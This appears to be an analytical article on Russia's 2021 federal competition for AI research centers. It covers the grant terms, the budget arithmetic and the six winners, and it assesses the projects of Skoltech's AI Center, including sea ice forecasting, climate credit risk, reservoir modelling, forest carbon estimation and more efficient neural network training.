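# Skoltech's AI Center and Russia's 2021 competition for AI research centers

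## The federal AI project and its terms for research centers, 2020 to July 2021

The Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, or Skoltech, is a graduate research university near Moscow. Skoltech says that a group of scientists founded it in 2011 and that it teaches master's programs in English in 11 technological disciplines. In October 2021 it became one of six institutions to win a Russian government grant for an AI research center. Evgeny Burnaev leads the unit the grant funded, now called the AI Center.

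The grant came from the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", a state program with its own budget, deadlines and numerical targets. Russian officials call such a program's master plan its passport. In *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (2020), the Government Commission on Digital Development scheduled the project for 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2024 and put the Ministry of Economic Development in charge. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko oversaw the project. Its stated goal was for companies and citizens to use products built mainly on Russian AI technology.

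The Commission budgeted 36.3 billion rubles for the four years, or roughly $480 million at the March 2021 exchange rate. Of this, 29.4 billion was federal money. The other 6.9 billion was "extra-budgetary" money, which had to come from outside the state budget and, for the research centers, mainly from companies.

Research centers had the third-largest share of the federal money, 5.7 billion rubles or about 19%. Grants for small AI firms and open-source developers came first with 7.1 billion, and specialized AI hardware second with 6 billion. The centers had almost all the money in the plan's scientific research section, where the Academy of Cryptography had 100 million rubles. The science ministry and the Russian Academy of Sciences were also asked for more publications from their existing programs, but the Commission allocated no money for this.

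### Targets for the six centers

The Commission wanted at least six centers and set joint targets for them. Five months later, the Russian Ministry of Economic Development divided these targets by six in *Draft Resolutions have been Prepared Concerning the Allocation of 16.5 Billion Rubles* (2021), making it clearer what a single university was committing to.

| Target | 2021, per center | 2022, per center | 2023, per center | 2024, per center | All six centers |
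|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at top AI conferences | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 90 over four years |
| Articles in Q1 journals | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 90 over four years |
| Software frameworks developed or updated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 a year from 2022 |
| Lecture courses and seminars (running total) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 by 2024 |
| Doctoral students on staff | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30 every year |
| Industrial partners | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

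A top conference here means one in the highest class of an international ranking of computer science venues, such as NeurIPS or ICML. That class is usually written A*, but it appears as A+ in some Russian documents. A Q1 journal is in the top quarter of its field by citations.

Fifteen conference papers and fifteen journal articles in four years is not a heavy load for a funded research group, but the requirement mattered more for the country as a whole. The first indicator in the passport is the yearly number of papers by Russian specialists at A* conferences, which was 33 in 2019 and had to reach 36 in 2021 and 90 in 2024. If the centers' papers count toward that figure, as its wording suggests, the six institutions had to supply 6 of the 36 papers in 2021 and 36 of the 90 in 2024, which is more than half of the planned growth.

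Winners chosen in October 2021 each had less than three months to meet the first-year quota of one conference paper and one journal article. Peer review alone can take that long, so any publication a center counted for 2021 was very probably based on work done before the grant.

The plan's headline measure for this budget line is the number of centers "supported", which had to be six in every year. Under *Распоряжение от 5 октября 2023 г. № 2715-р* (2023), a Russian government order that released another 107.2 million rubles for research centers, a center counts as supported once it has signed a grant agreement with the body that administers the grants, so only the targets in the table bear on what a center does afterwards.

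### The rules of July 2021

The Ministry published a draft of the grant rules in January 2021, in a package of seven draft decrees, so that outsiders could review them for corruption risks. The government adopted the final version on 5 July as decree No. 1120. Its full title, which the government's 2023 order repeats, covers research centers in AI, "including" "strong" AI, trusted AI systems and the ethics of using AI. Trusted AI is roughly AI whose security and behavior people can rely on. Strong AI is a looser term, which ITMO University, another eventual winner, uses for AI that can match the creative work of a professional such as a designer or an engineer.

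Under the decree, the federal subsidy went first to the Analytical Center for the Government of the Russian Federation, a nonprofit organization. As the operator, the Center ran the competition and passed the money on as grants. The Ministry was responsible for forming a working group of AI experts and officials, which picked the winners.

Karina Kamalova, in *Universities and organizations will receive grants to fund their AI research centers*, summarized the terms from the Cabinet's website. Eligibility was wide, since both universities and other organizations could apply. A winner could spend the grant on:

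- the center's staff
- software, equipment and accessories
- taking part in international scientific conferences
- services that the center needs in order to function

The government decree includes conference travel. This makes sense given the publication targets, because someone normally has to attend an A* conference to present a paper there.

The competition opened on 15 July. According to Skoltech's *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021), it covered 14 areas of AI. Some were technical, such as tools for analyzing and verifying AI systems. Others were fields of application: medicine, urban infrastructure, agriculture and food production, environmental monitoring, robotics and industrial automation, and services. Biometrics and cybersecurity were grouped under cross-industry technologies, and the ethics of AI was listed separately. Grigory Andrushchak,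 who headed the Analytical Center's office for the project, said an expert council of "dozens of top AI professionals" chose the priorities. The range was so broad that probably few serious AI groups were excluded by subject.

The requirement that every applicant have an industrial partner was much more likely to shut them out. ITMO University called it the key condition for applying. As Skoltech described it, the partner would decide what the center should focus on and pay for the relevant part of the research and development. Even a university with strong publications therefore could not compete unless a company was willing to commit money.

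The Ministry also approved a guideline that defined the end product an AI research center had to produce as a software application, or a combined hardware and software application, at a high level of technological maturity. Technological maturity measures how far a technology has moved from an idea toward a working system in real use. A prototype that runs only in the laboratory would normally not be mature enough.

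Alexander Kuleshov, then Skoltech's president, welcomed the competition, from which Skoltech stood to gain. He warned that falling behind in AI would lead to "the degradation of the country".

### Usable products and publication counts

At a 2021 briefing on the federal project, which Realnoe Vremya reported in *Vyacheslav Fedulov*, Vladislav Fedulov, a deputy minister of economic development, said that research could not be the project's only result. He said the Ministry wanted solutions that businesses would use immediately, not "a pile of papers that will lie in cabinets" and serve for reports. To that end, a Ministry order listed 88 tasks for AI. When the competition for centers opened, Fedulov told applicants that the jury would give particular weight to applications that companies, public authorities or individuals could have "in the short term". The benefits he had in mind were better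 planning and forecasting, automation of routine factory work, safer conditions for workers, autonomous robots and smarter logistics.

Two of the six targets count scientific papers, and none counts products in use, paying customers or money saved. The software frameworks come closest, but a framework is a toolkit for developers, and a center could release and update one every year without any company adopting it. In principle, a center could have met every target in the Commission's plan and still produced just what Fedulov was complaining about.

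In the Ministry's defense, Fedulov was talking about the whole federal project, most of which paid for start-ups, pilot installations and hardware, and his phrase about papers that "serve for reports" could refer to bureaucratic paperwork at least as easily as to NeurIPS articles. The July 2021 rules also added a definition of the end product and gave the partner a say over research topics. Both were missing from the August 2020 targets, and both push a center toward something a company can use.

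The two demands still require different work. Reviewers at a top conference look for a new method that beats earlier ones on public data. An oil company or a bank mostly wants a reliable system that fits its own data, which it may prefer to keep secret. One team can do both, and the paper quotas were low enough to leave time for both. But the publication targets were always going to be the easier demand to check, because an outsider can easily count papers but not easily judge how mature a product is.

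### Adding up the money

Published accounts give at least five funding totals for the research centers: 4.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.7 and 7 billion rubles. Nearly all of them are consistent after accounting for the years and funding sources each one covers.

Kamalova reported that a single grant was capped at 150.4 million rubles for 2021 and 250.6 million for "subsequent years". The second figure must be a limit for each later year, not for all of them together, because only that reading matches the 5.4 billion rubles that the government announced in July 2021. One year at 150.4 million and three at 250.6 million make 902.2 million per center, or 5.41 billion for six centers. If the second cap covered all the later years together, six grants would total only 2.4 billion. ICT.Moscow, in *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021), gave "up to" 1 billion rubles per center,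 apparently the same 902 million rounded up.

The Commission had planned 5.68 billion rubles of federal money, about 271 million more than the six grants could use.

| Million rubles | 2021 | Each year, 2022–2024 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal money in the passport | 947.4 | 1,578.9 | 5,684.2 |
| The same, less 5% | 900.0 | 1,500.0 | 5,400.0 |
| Six grants at the cap | 902.4 | 1,503.6 | 5,413.2 |
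| Planned extra-budgetary money | 180.0 | 480.0 | 1,620.0 |

Taking 5% off 947.4 million and 1,578.9 million leaves 900 million and 1,500 million, or 150 million and 250 million per center. The planners therefore seem to have started with round sums for the grants, rather than adding up costs such as salaries and computers, and then increased them so that the operator could keep 5% to cover running the competition and administering the money. The final caps are slightly above the round sums, which leaves 4.8% for the operator.

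This is an inference from arithmetic, but another line of the same budget supports it. The Skolkovo Foundation, a separate body that funded pilot installations of AI in companies, had 5.26 billion rubles of federal money in the passport. Deducting 5% leaves 5 billion, the sum that companies were expected to add. Realnoe Vremya described the pilots as funded half by the state and half by business, and the two shares are equal only after the 5% is deducted.

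The figure of 4.1 billion, which Kamalova also reported, covers only 2021 to 2023. It matches the federal line for those years, including the operator's share. The 5.2 billion figure is harder to explain. It is the sum of the yearly amounts that the Ministry of Economic Development gave in January 2021 for the same period. The Ministry called this budget money, but the federal line is more than a billion lower. With the partners' money included, the passport total for those years is 5.25 billion, so the Ministry may have combined federal and partner money.

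The remaining figure, 7 billion, combines the 5.4 billion in grants with 1.62 billion from outside the state budget. Realnoe Vremya reported that a third of this total was extra-budgetary, but the planned 1.62 billion is only 23% of it. If this is an error, it may come from confusing a share of the grants with a share of the total, since 1.62 billion is 30% of the grants.

The plan called for an average of 270 million rubles in outside money per center over four years, with 30 million in 2021 and 80 million in each later year. The state would pay about 3.3 rubles overall for every ruble from a partner, and five in the first year. These terms were generous to the companies, given that they were to choose the direction of the research. In the Skolkovo pilots, companies installing a system for their own use had to match the state's money in full. Research is a riskier purchase, so the state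 may have had to ask companies for a smaller share to attract any partners.

These figures are planning averages for six centers. Neither Kamalova's summary of the 2021 rules nor Skoltech's announcement mentions a minimum share that each partner had to pay. Skoltech (2025) reported an explicit minimum for the 2025 competition, which required industrial partners to cover at least 30% of a center's budget every year.

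## The October 2021 selection and Skoltech's winning program

Thirty-six organizations entered the competition and nine made the shortlist, according to ITMO.NEWS, the news site of ITMO University. ICT.Moscow published the names of the six winners on 5 October 2021, less than three months after applications opened. The winners were Skoltech, ITMO, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), HSE University, Innopolis University and the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS).

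According to HSE University, the Analytical Center formed an expert council, on Chernyshenko's instructions, to review the applications. A working group chaired by Chernyshenko, which included 16 experts, then met and voted for the strongest. It is unclear who cut the field from 36 to nine, though it was probably the expert council.

Neither the government nor the winners appear to have published scores, weighted criteria, or the names of the 16 experts and the three losing finalists. The public criteria come from the July call, which required an industrial partner and gave preference to applications that people could use soon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Skoltech came first or sixth, or whether any of the experts had ties to an applicant or its corporate partner.

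Kamalova's *Six research centers in Russia will receive grants to create AI centers* also lists the Gubkin oil and gas university, more than once. This looks like a translation error, since the other announcements all give the six names above.

Kamalova's report, which relays a statement from Chernyshenko's office, lists the most popular subjects among applicants as cross-industry technologies, AI for particular sectors of the economy, "optimization of managerial decisions", medicine and industry. Skoltech described its program in similar words to the managerial category, as AI to "optimize management decision-making on carbon footprint reduction". It therefore probably won under that category, one of the more popular ones, and not under environmental monitoring, which was a separate area in the call.

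### The other five winners

The table combines the 2021 announcements from ITMO and HSE with articles that the centers, including those at MIPT and ISP RAS, published a year later in a special issue of *Доклады Российской академии наук*, a journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

| Winner | Program | Companies involved |
|---|---|---|
| ITMO | "Strong AI in Industry": software for the creative work of engineers, designers and managers, such as planning the development of oil and gas deposits | Gazprom Neft; Russian branches of Siemens and Huawei |
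| MIPT | Applied AI systems: conversational assistants, robots and driverless vehicles, for online retail and other uses | Sber |
| HSE | AI for business, law and education, among other areas, and new methods to overcome the limits of existing ones | Sber, Yandex, MTS AI |
| Innopolis | Cross-industry tools that support decisions in medicine, industrial safety and the search for new materials | Tatneft, Sibur, Russian Post and others |
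| ISP RAS | Trusted AI: tools to detect and counter attacks on machine learning models, and vetted versions of common AI software | Industrial partners, without names |

The journal articles are best read as the centers' accounts of themselves. The journal's editor, Alexei Semenov, credited the idea for the issue to Sber, Russia's largest bank and a partner of at least three of the six centers. The journal received all six articles on 28 October 2022 and accepted them within a week.

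The same few companies worked with more than one center. Sber worked with Skoltech, HSE and MIPT, and the oil company Gazprom Neft with ITMO and Skoltech. On its page *Academic partners*, Sber later counted 29 studies that it had commissioned from AI centers under the federal project, including centers outside the original six. The Russian state controls both Sber and Gazprom Neft, so money from "outside the state budget" was not necessarily private. Skoltech (2023) reported that Maxim Reshetnikov, the minister of economic development, nonetheless called the 2.5 billion rubles that the six centers had attracted by July 2023 "private investment".

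All six programs promised something practical, but later assessments differed on whether the centers delivered it. ITMO University reported that Chernyshenko's working group reviewed the centers in 2022 and approved their further plans, and that he was pleased the winners had "ready-to-use solutions" only six months after the selection. Work on products ready that soon very likely began before the grants. In March 2023, however, the nonprofit Digital Economy, in *Представлена концепция отбора исследовательских центров в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, criticized the same centers for concentrating "only" on fundamental research. It presented the next competition, which would fund centers for particular industries, as the remedy. "Only" is too strong, because one of the centers, ISP RAS, had by then given its vetted software to companies for trial use. Still, the criticism is awkward for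 the jury, which was supposed to favor applications with early uses.

### Skoltech's plan

Skoltech (2021) announced its win on 13 October in *Skoltech to create AI research center for carbon footprint reduction*. It said the grant was worth "up to 1 billion rubles", the same rounded maximum that ICT.Moscow had given.

Skoltech also wrote that the center would launch "by 2024". But Burnaev, Bernstein, Vanovskiy and colleagues, who are on the center's staff, date it to 2021 in *Фундаментальные исследования и разработки в области прикладного искусственного интеллекта* (2022). HSE University's *AI Research Centre* also gives 2021 for the HSE center, while MIPT's article gives 2022 for its own. The funding ended in 2024, which fits ICT.Moscow's wording, "through 2024". The Russian preposition *до* can mean either "until" or "by", which may be why Skoltech gave the end date as a launch date. The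 centers could not have waited until 2024 to launch, because their publication targets began in 2021.

The program was meant to help managers decide how to reduce their organizations' carbon footprint, the greenhouse gases an organization emits or causes others to emit. Skoltech named three "possible applications".

One was a set of models to monitor greenhouse gas emissions and absorption. These would combine satellite data, which cover large areas but measure gases indirectly, with detailed readings from "carbon polygons", small test sites where scientists measure how much greenhouse gas the land releases and absorbs. The models would produce a carbon balance, which compares emissions with absorption.

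Skoltech also planned a platform for companies to manage ESG risks, which are environmental, social and governance problems that could cost a company money. These risks cover more than a company's carbon footprint, or its own effect on the climate. They also include damage to the company from climate events, such as a flood that closes its factory. A manager could use the same platform to deal with both, although better flood forecasts would not reduce the company's emissions.

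The last application was a "self-learning reservoir model" for carbon capture and storage, in which a company captures carbon dioxide and pumps it underground into porous rock. Engineers must choose where and how fast to inject the gas without seeing the rock. A reservoir model lets them compare injection plans on a computer, and a self-learning one would adjust itself as new measurements came in.

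To build these tools, the team planned to work on two kinds of general methods: physics-informed machine learning, which combines data with known physical equations, and ways to train and run neural networks with less computing. Using less computing would also reduce the networks' own carbon footprint. Burnaev and colleagues argued that shortening a large model's training reduces the cost and carbon emissions of that training by the same proportion.

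Burnaev, then an associate professor, was to lead the center. Two existing Skoltech units joined the program: the AI Technology Center under Ivan Oseledets and the Energy Transition and ESG Center under Andrei Osiptsov. The grant brought together established groups, so the short first-year deadline was much less of a problem than it would have been for a new laboratory.

Skoltech expected the technology to lower emissions, make companies more attractive to shareholders and raise their revenues. It announced no numerical target for any of these, so nobody could later judge whether the center had achieved the goal in its title.

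### What the companies committed to

Representatives of four companies praised the new center in Skoltech's announcement, but only Sber's mentioned funding it. Maxim Eremenko, who headed the bank's AI and machine learning department, said Sber had signed a co-financing agreement with Skoltech so they could compete for the grant together. He gave the planned ESG applications as the reason. Neither Sber nor Skoltech gave the amount.

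Timur Supataev of Gazprom Neft spoke only in general terms about the value of "this kind of research centers". He also headed an industry association for AI and welcomed ITMO's center in the same month, so his quotation alone is weak evidence that Gazprom Neft had any role at Skoltech. The 2022 article is much better evidence, because in it Burnaev and colleagues described two projects for the company, the self-learning reservoir model and forecasts of Arctic sea ice.

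Pavel Glotov, the head of CityAir, said his company and Skoltech were already working together on high-resolution weather forecasts, using models that combined physics with machine learning. By 2022 the center also had a project to improve and expand CityAir's air-quality monitoring system.

These projects do not prove that Gazprom Neft or CityAir paid. Burnaev and colleagues introduced their list as pilot projects for the center's industrial partners and for key enterprises in the economy, without saying which companies were partners. Gazprom Neft was probably a paying partner, given the size of the reservoir project, but the only agreement on record from 2021 is Sber's.

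Yandex, the Russian internet company, appears to have been only a supporter. Alexander Krainov, who led its machine intelligence laboratory, welcomed the "generous investment" in computer science and looked forward to more good graduates. The 2022 list includes no project for Yandex. The company partnered instead with HSE, where researchers were to study pricing on crowdsourcing platforms and the reliability of self-driving software. Yandex planned to use the results in two of its services.

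The companies' interests also seem to have pulled the program away from carbon. Skoltech had presented its reservoir model as a tool for storing carbon dioxide, but a year after the award the model's purpose was to extract more oil with less environmental damage. Burnaev and colleagues attributed its economic value to recovering more hydrocarbons and drilling fewer badly placed wells, and their account of it does not mention carbon dioxide. For Sber, the ESG work had become a way to account for risk when lending to industrial companies. The work on sea ice and air quality was useful, but it did not address greenhouse gas emissions.

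The 2021 rules made some drift of this kind likely because they gave the partner a say in what a center would study, and an oil company has a more immediate use for oil than for a carbon store. The article covered only some of the center's projects, and it still listed carbon footprint decisions first among the center's tasks. But it now placed them in a wider program for "sustainable development" that also included extreme events, economic risks and predictive analytics. It called the center the Research Center for Applied AI, a name that no longer mentioned carbon.

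### Kuleshov's explanation of the win

Alexander Kuleshov said it was "no wonder" that Skoltech had won, since its researchers accounted for "nearly 40%" of all Russian A* publications on AI.

He did not say which years or conferences he had counted, or how he had treated papers with authors from several institutions. The treatment of joint papers could change the figure a lot. Oseledets, for example, also co-wrote ISP RAS's 2022 article, which credited Skoltech researchers with a method for certifying that a neural network can withstand attacks. Both institutions could reasonably count that article as theirs. If every institution counts its joint papers in full, the national shares add up to more than 100%.

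The claim is at least plausible in size. According to the federal plan, Russia produced 33 A* papers in 2019, and 40% of that is about 13. But HSE was a serious rival. Dmitry Vetrov, a professor there, said that staff of its computer science faculty would present ten papers at NeurIPS in December 2021. He too cited strong research groups as a reason for HSE's win, along with support from its industrial partners.

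If Kuleshov was roughly right, Skoltech was already publishing almost as many top conference papers in one year as its new center had to produce in four, although the center presumably had to credit its papers to the grant. His figure may well have helped Skoltech's application, but without the scores there is no way to know how much the papers counted.

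## The center's research under the first grant, 2021 to 2024

By the end of 2022 Burnaev's center had five faculty members and more than 120 researchers and engineers, according to Skoltech's *Annual Report 2022*. It was one of four "project centers", a type of unit that Skoltech created in 2021 to develop technology and get an economic return from its use in Russia.

The center organized its work around shared tools that it could adapt for different clients. KAUST (2022), a Saudi university, published an abstract for a talk about the center in which the speaker named three software frameworks. Two match the general methods in the 2021 plan, physics-informed learning and neural networks that need less computing power. The third combines different kinds of data, such as satellite images and sensor readings.

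Burnaev and colleagues named five directions of applied work in their 2022 article, the fullest account of the research. The table lists each direction with the project that fits it best.

| Direction | What the center built | Data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental monitoring | Arctic sea ice forecasts | Satellite ice maps, weather forecasts | About 25% less error than assuming no change |
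| Extreme events | Probabilities of strong wind, floods, hail and drought | Climate data, emissions scenarios | Estimates for squares of 27 by 27 km, with no accuracy figure |
| Economic and social risks of climate change | Models of thawing ground and of credit risk | Permafrost measurements, among others | Credit model needs recalibrating "much less often", with no figure |
| Carbon and ESG decisions | Software for the carbon balance of forests | Satellite data and forest statistics | No accuracy figure |
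| Predictive analytics | Parts of a self-learning oil reservoir model | Well measurements, seismic surveys | Better than two standard methods, with no figure |

Only the sea ice work has a published error figure. Research on more efficient training of neural networks, which spans the five directions, produced one other number.

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the center's first full year. MIT, Skoltech's founding partner, ended the partnership, and the United States imposed sanctions on Skoltech. More than 40 agreements with American and European institutions ended or went on hold. Skoltech reported that the sanctions interrupted work with Philips, Huawei and Samsung at Oseledets's AI Technology Center, but it reported no such interruption at Burnaev's center.

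### Climate risks for a lender

Floods and thawing ground can leave Sber's industrial borrowers unable to repay their loans. Burnaev and colleagues therefore estimated how likely these hazards are in different parts of Russia, then added climate risk to a model of credit risk.

The researchers calculated the probability of winds above 20 meters per second, river floods, hail and drought. For hail, they used the probability of convection, the strong rising air that produces thunderstorms. For drought, they used the Palmer index, which compares the soil's supply of moisture with the demand for it. The flood forecasts also varied with the assumed level of future greenhouse gas emissions.

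A 27 by 27 km square could easily contain both a factory on a riverbank and another on a hill above it, though only the first is likely to flood. The maps are probably better for comparing regions or checking a large portfolio of loans than for pricing a loan to one factory.

For permafrost, the team started from physical equations for how heat moves through the ground, then trained machine learning models on measurements from a global permafrost monitoring network. Burnaev and colleagues report that these models refined the physics-based forecasts and sped up the calculations, but do not say by how much.

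They found that the credit model needed recalibrating much less often when they modeled volatility differently. That saves a bank's analysts some work, but it is not evidence that the model predicts defaults any better.

### The self-learning reservoir model

Engineers start building a reservoir model from measurements of the rock, then adjust it until the past production it calculates matches what the wells produced. Burnaev and colleagues wrote that building a model of a field can take up to six months. They wanted to cut this to a few weeks, automate most of the steps, and give each production forecast an uncertainty range.

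They began by combining the measurements, which differ a lot in coverage and reliability. An instrument lowered into a well measures only the rock beside it. A well test covers a wider area, and a seismic survey covers the whole field but can be interpreted in several ways. The center's algorithm estimates the rock's permeability, or how easily fluid passes through it, as a weighted average of nearby measurements. It adjusts the weights for the quality of each source.

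The team tested the algorithm by hiding each measurement in turn and predicting it from the rest. They reported that it did considerably better than kriging, a standard way to fill in a map between known points, and better than spectral modeling. Without error figures, an outsider can't tell whether the difference would change a drilling decision.

The team also trained generative networks to draw many plausible maps of the same field, because sparse data always fit more than one. A geologist can steer the maps by specifying, for example, how the sediment was laid down. The center was also applying its basic research on optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, to these maps. It had published work on the subject at the A* conference ICLR. Researchers had used these methods to sharpen photographs, and Burnaev and colleagues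 hoped they would be as accurate on maps of rock, but those experiments were still under way.

The hardest part was adjusting the model to past production. Each trial requires running a slow simulator, and a detailed model can have millions of adjustable values. The center planned to do most of the adjusting with a fast, approximate "proxy" model and to use the accurate simulator only at the end. Burnaev and colleagues intended to make the proxy faster and more accurate with physics-informed neural networks, which they called one of the center's most promising and important directions.

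### How physics-informed learning works

An ordinary neural network learns by reducing its error on measured data. A physics-informed one also pays a penalty when its predictions break a known equation. Training looks for the network with the lowest total:

L = E_data + λ × E_physics

E_data is the average squared difference between predictions and measurements. E_physics is the average squared amount by which the predictions violate the equation, and λ is a weight the researcher chooses.

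In a made-up example, three equally spaced wells along a line have pressure readings of 100, 94 and 80 bar. If fluid flows steadily through uniform rock, pressure must fall in a straight line, so the left value minus twice the middle value plus the right value should be zero. For these readings it is 100 − 188 + 80 = −8, and the squared violation is 64.

| Prediction (bar) | E_data | E_physics | L when λ = 0.1 | L when λ = 0.01 |
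|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 94, 80 (matches every reading) | 0 | 64 | 6.4 | 0.64 |
| 101, 91, 81 (straight line) | 3.67 | 0 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

With λ at 0.1, the network's output stays close to the straight line, as if the middle reading were partly a measurement error, while with λ at 0.01 it stays close to the reading. Either result could be wrong, because the rock may not be uniform or the gauge may be faulty. The penalty is useful because a computer can check the equation anywhere, including where nobody has drilled.

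*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) includes a reservoir example from outside Skoltech. Researchers trained a network on 500 simulated cases of oil and water flowing through rock, using both kinds of error. Its predictions of pressure and saturation had an R² above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match with the simulator. A similar network without the physics penalty also had an R² above 0.95, so the penalty may have added little by this measure. The penalty should matter more when data are scarce, as they usually are underground.

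The center had no results from physics-informed networks on reservoirs by late 2022. Burnaev and colleagues described that work as still in progress.

### Sea ice forecasts for Gazprom Neft

The sea ice project is much easier to assess, because *Data-Driven Short-Term Daily Operational Sea Ice Regional Forecasting* (Grigoryev, Trofimov and colleagues, 2022) describes its design in detail. Its co-authors included two Gazprom Neft employees and several oceanographers. Much of the earlier research had predicted monthly averages or relied on weather records that become available only later. A ship's captain needs a forecast for the coming days, so the team used only data that would be available in time.

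The team studied the Barents and Kara seas, the Labrador Sea and the Laptev Sea, and divided each region into 180,000 cells of 5 by 5 km. They took the percentage of ice cover in each cell from Japanese satellite data, and added temperature, pressure and wind from the US government's global weather forecasts. A U-Net, a type of neural network designed for processing images, used recent ice maps to predict new ones for up to ten days ahead. A U-Net condenses an image to capture large patterns and then rebuilds it at full size.

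The ice data ran from July 2012 to January 2022, about 3,490 days. Grigoryev and colleagues gave the figure as 6,970, apparently counting the satellite's two daily maps separately. They trained the network on data up to 2019, used data from 2020 to choose between versions, and kept data from 2021 for the final test.

Their main measure was the average error in ice cover. If the forecast for a cell is 70% and the true figure is 60%, the error is 10 percentage points. They compared the network with simple rules, including "persistence", which assumes that the ice will stay as it is today. The network's daily error was about a quarter lower than persistence's in all three regions.

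Persistence is a reasonable baseline for short forecasts because the ice in these regions changes in only about half of the months. But the network was not compared with a physical model of ocean and ice, the main alternative for a shipping company. The result therefore does not show that the network is more accurate than such models, although it needs much less computing once trained. The final test also covered only one year.

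Grigoryev and colleagues linked the project to carbon emissions because better forecasts can shorten the routes of oil and gas tankers and reduce the use of icebreakers. But their three metrics measure errors in the ice forecast, not fuel use or emissions. Easier shipping could also make Arctic oil more profitable to extract.

### From a satellite image to a carbon figure

The work closest to the 2021 plan was software to estimate the carbon balance of forests. A satellite can't see carbon in a tree, so researchers estimate something visible first. *High carbon stock mapping at large scale with optical satellite imagery* (2021), which is not Skoltech's work, is a clear example of the method:

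1. A satellite photographs the forest in several wavelengths of light.
2. A neural network estimates the height of the treetops in each cell of 10 by 10 meters. It learns to do this from places where a laser in space has measured the height.
3. Five smaller networks convert the height map into carbon per hectare, and the researchers average their answers.

In 2022, Svetlana Illarionova, Dmitry Shadrin and other members of the Skoltech program published a paper on estimating canopy height from satellite images with neural networks. *High-resolution canopy height map in the Landes forest (France)* (2022) cites it.

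Small errors in tree height become larger errors in carbon. Researchers often calculate carbon from a power of height. Suppose, for illustration, that a forest holds 0.2 × h² tonnes of carbon per hectare, where h is the height in meters. If the trees are 20 meters tall, the forest holds 80 tonnes per hectare. If the network estimates 22 meters, the carbon estimate is 96.8 tonnes, so a 10% error in height becomes a 21% error in carbon.

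A carbon balance is even harder to estimate because it depends on the change from year to year. If the same forest gains one tonne per hectare a year, a one-meter error in height corresponds to about eight years of growth, so comparing two satellite estimates could easily produce a false gain or loss.

Skoltech and Sber combined satellite images with a model of how forests grow and decay. According to *Decarbonization*, published by the Russian software industry association RUSSOFT, their data covered more than 6.5 million hectares of forest, an area about the size of Latvia, from 2010 to 2020. The researchers used neural networks to analyze the satellite data and models of the full carbon cycle to estimate carbon stocks and flows. They planned to keep developing and testing the software until the end of 2024.

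Such software could matter for policy because, according to RUSSOFT, the Russian government's draft climate plan relied on forests for half of the net reduction in emissions. An accurate estimate of how much forests absorb might support that plan or undermine it.

### Cheaper training of neural networks

Burnaev and colleagues quantified only one carbon saving, in AI itself. They pointed out that training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, would take about 8,650 months on a single Nvidia V100 graphics card. Even a 10% cut would save 72 years of that card's time.

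Much of their work aimed to reduce the memory used in training. During training, a network calculates its answer layer by layer and stores intermediate values. It then works backward, using the stored values to calculate how to change each weight. The team stored less precise versions of some of these values. For example, three bits are enough to record which of eight slopes applies at a given point, while an exact number would take 16 or 32 bits. This makes the weight changes slightly inaccurate, but the freed memory lets the computer process more examples at once, which can shorten training.

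The center's researchers also compressed the weights. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has a million numbers. If the product of a 1,000 by 10 table and a 10 by 1,000 table is close enough to the original table, the computer needs to store only 20,000. The center used a more elaborate version of this idea, called the tensor train format.

Another part of the project divided the work among many processors so that none sat idle while data moved between them. This required rewriting the training code from scratch, which the team acknowledged was slow.

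Burnaev and colleagues had already used some of these methods to train ruDALL-E "Malevich", Sber's image generator. They reported 15% savings in a sentence that lists memory, computing, energy and carbon footprint, but it is unclear whether the figure also applies to memory. They did not give the total energy used, so nobody can convert the 15% into tonnes of carbon dioxide. The project had a different stated purpose for Sber, which was to analyze corporate information more efficiently.

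Credit for this work belongs at least partly to Oseledets, who co-wrote all five papers that the article cites for the project.

### From prototypes to use by companies

The reservoir model had reached a pilot version for Gazprom Neft by 2023. Skoltech reported that Reshetnikov, at a meeting of the six centers, praised it for reducing exploration and drilling costs and increasing oil recovery, but Skoltech gave no amounts. Burnaev said that a prototype of the wider platform for monitoring and managing risks would be complete in 2024. He expected several of its services to begin commercial operation "next year", and named the reservoir model and the forecasts of ice and emergencies as examples, but not the carbon balance of forests.

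Work on carbon storage, the original purpose of the reservoir model, continued elsewhere at Skoltech. *Technologies that change the world*, part of Skoltech's annual report for 2024, credits the Energy Transition center and Gazprom Neft with a simulator for storing carbon dioxide underground. The simulator calculates how the gas flows and whether the pressure could crack the rock above or activate a fault. In test calculations, its results closely matched those of other simulators. An energy company in the Orenburg Region had asked for a pilot injection in 2027–28. The Energy Transition center had joined the 2021 program, so the simulator may be partly a result of that program, but Skoltech did not describe it as self-learning or credit Burnaev's center.

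The center's patent and software filings also had little to do with carbon. For 2022 Skoltech listed two patent applications, one for predicting how wildfires spread and one for identifying the ultimate owners of companies. It also registered a program for the ownership method and two for EpiDetect, a prototype from the center's biomedical work.

Skoltech put the center's research funding for 2022 to 2024 at 1.4 billion rubles, of which the federal grant could supply at most 752 million. Burnaev said some of the money came from industrial partners and from Russian and foreign science foundations.

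There is much less evidence that companies used the results in their daily business. Burnaev wrote in the 2022 report that "major industrial corporations" were already using the center's platform solutions. Skoltech repeated this on the center's web page without naming a company or a product. The best documented case is the training of Sber's image generator, which has a named system and a measured saving. Gazprom Neft helped to write the sea ice paper and had a pilot of the reservoir model, but neither fact shows that its engineers or captains relied on the software.

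Skoltech was sometimes much more specific about technology from its other centers. Its 2024 report named the steel company NLMK as a full-scale user of Skoltech's system for predicting faults in power line insulators, and put the savings at up to 6 million rubles a year per 1,000 km of line. The report's list of technologies that includes this system has no product from the AI Center.

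## Reported results and the second federal grant, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the last year of the original federal project, Russian researchers published 165 AI articles in Q1 journals and 111 papers at A* conferences, according to the science ministry's notice *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*. The target for each was 90.

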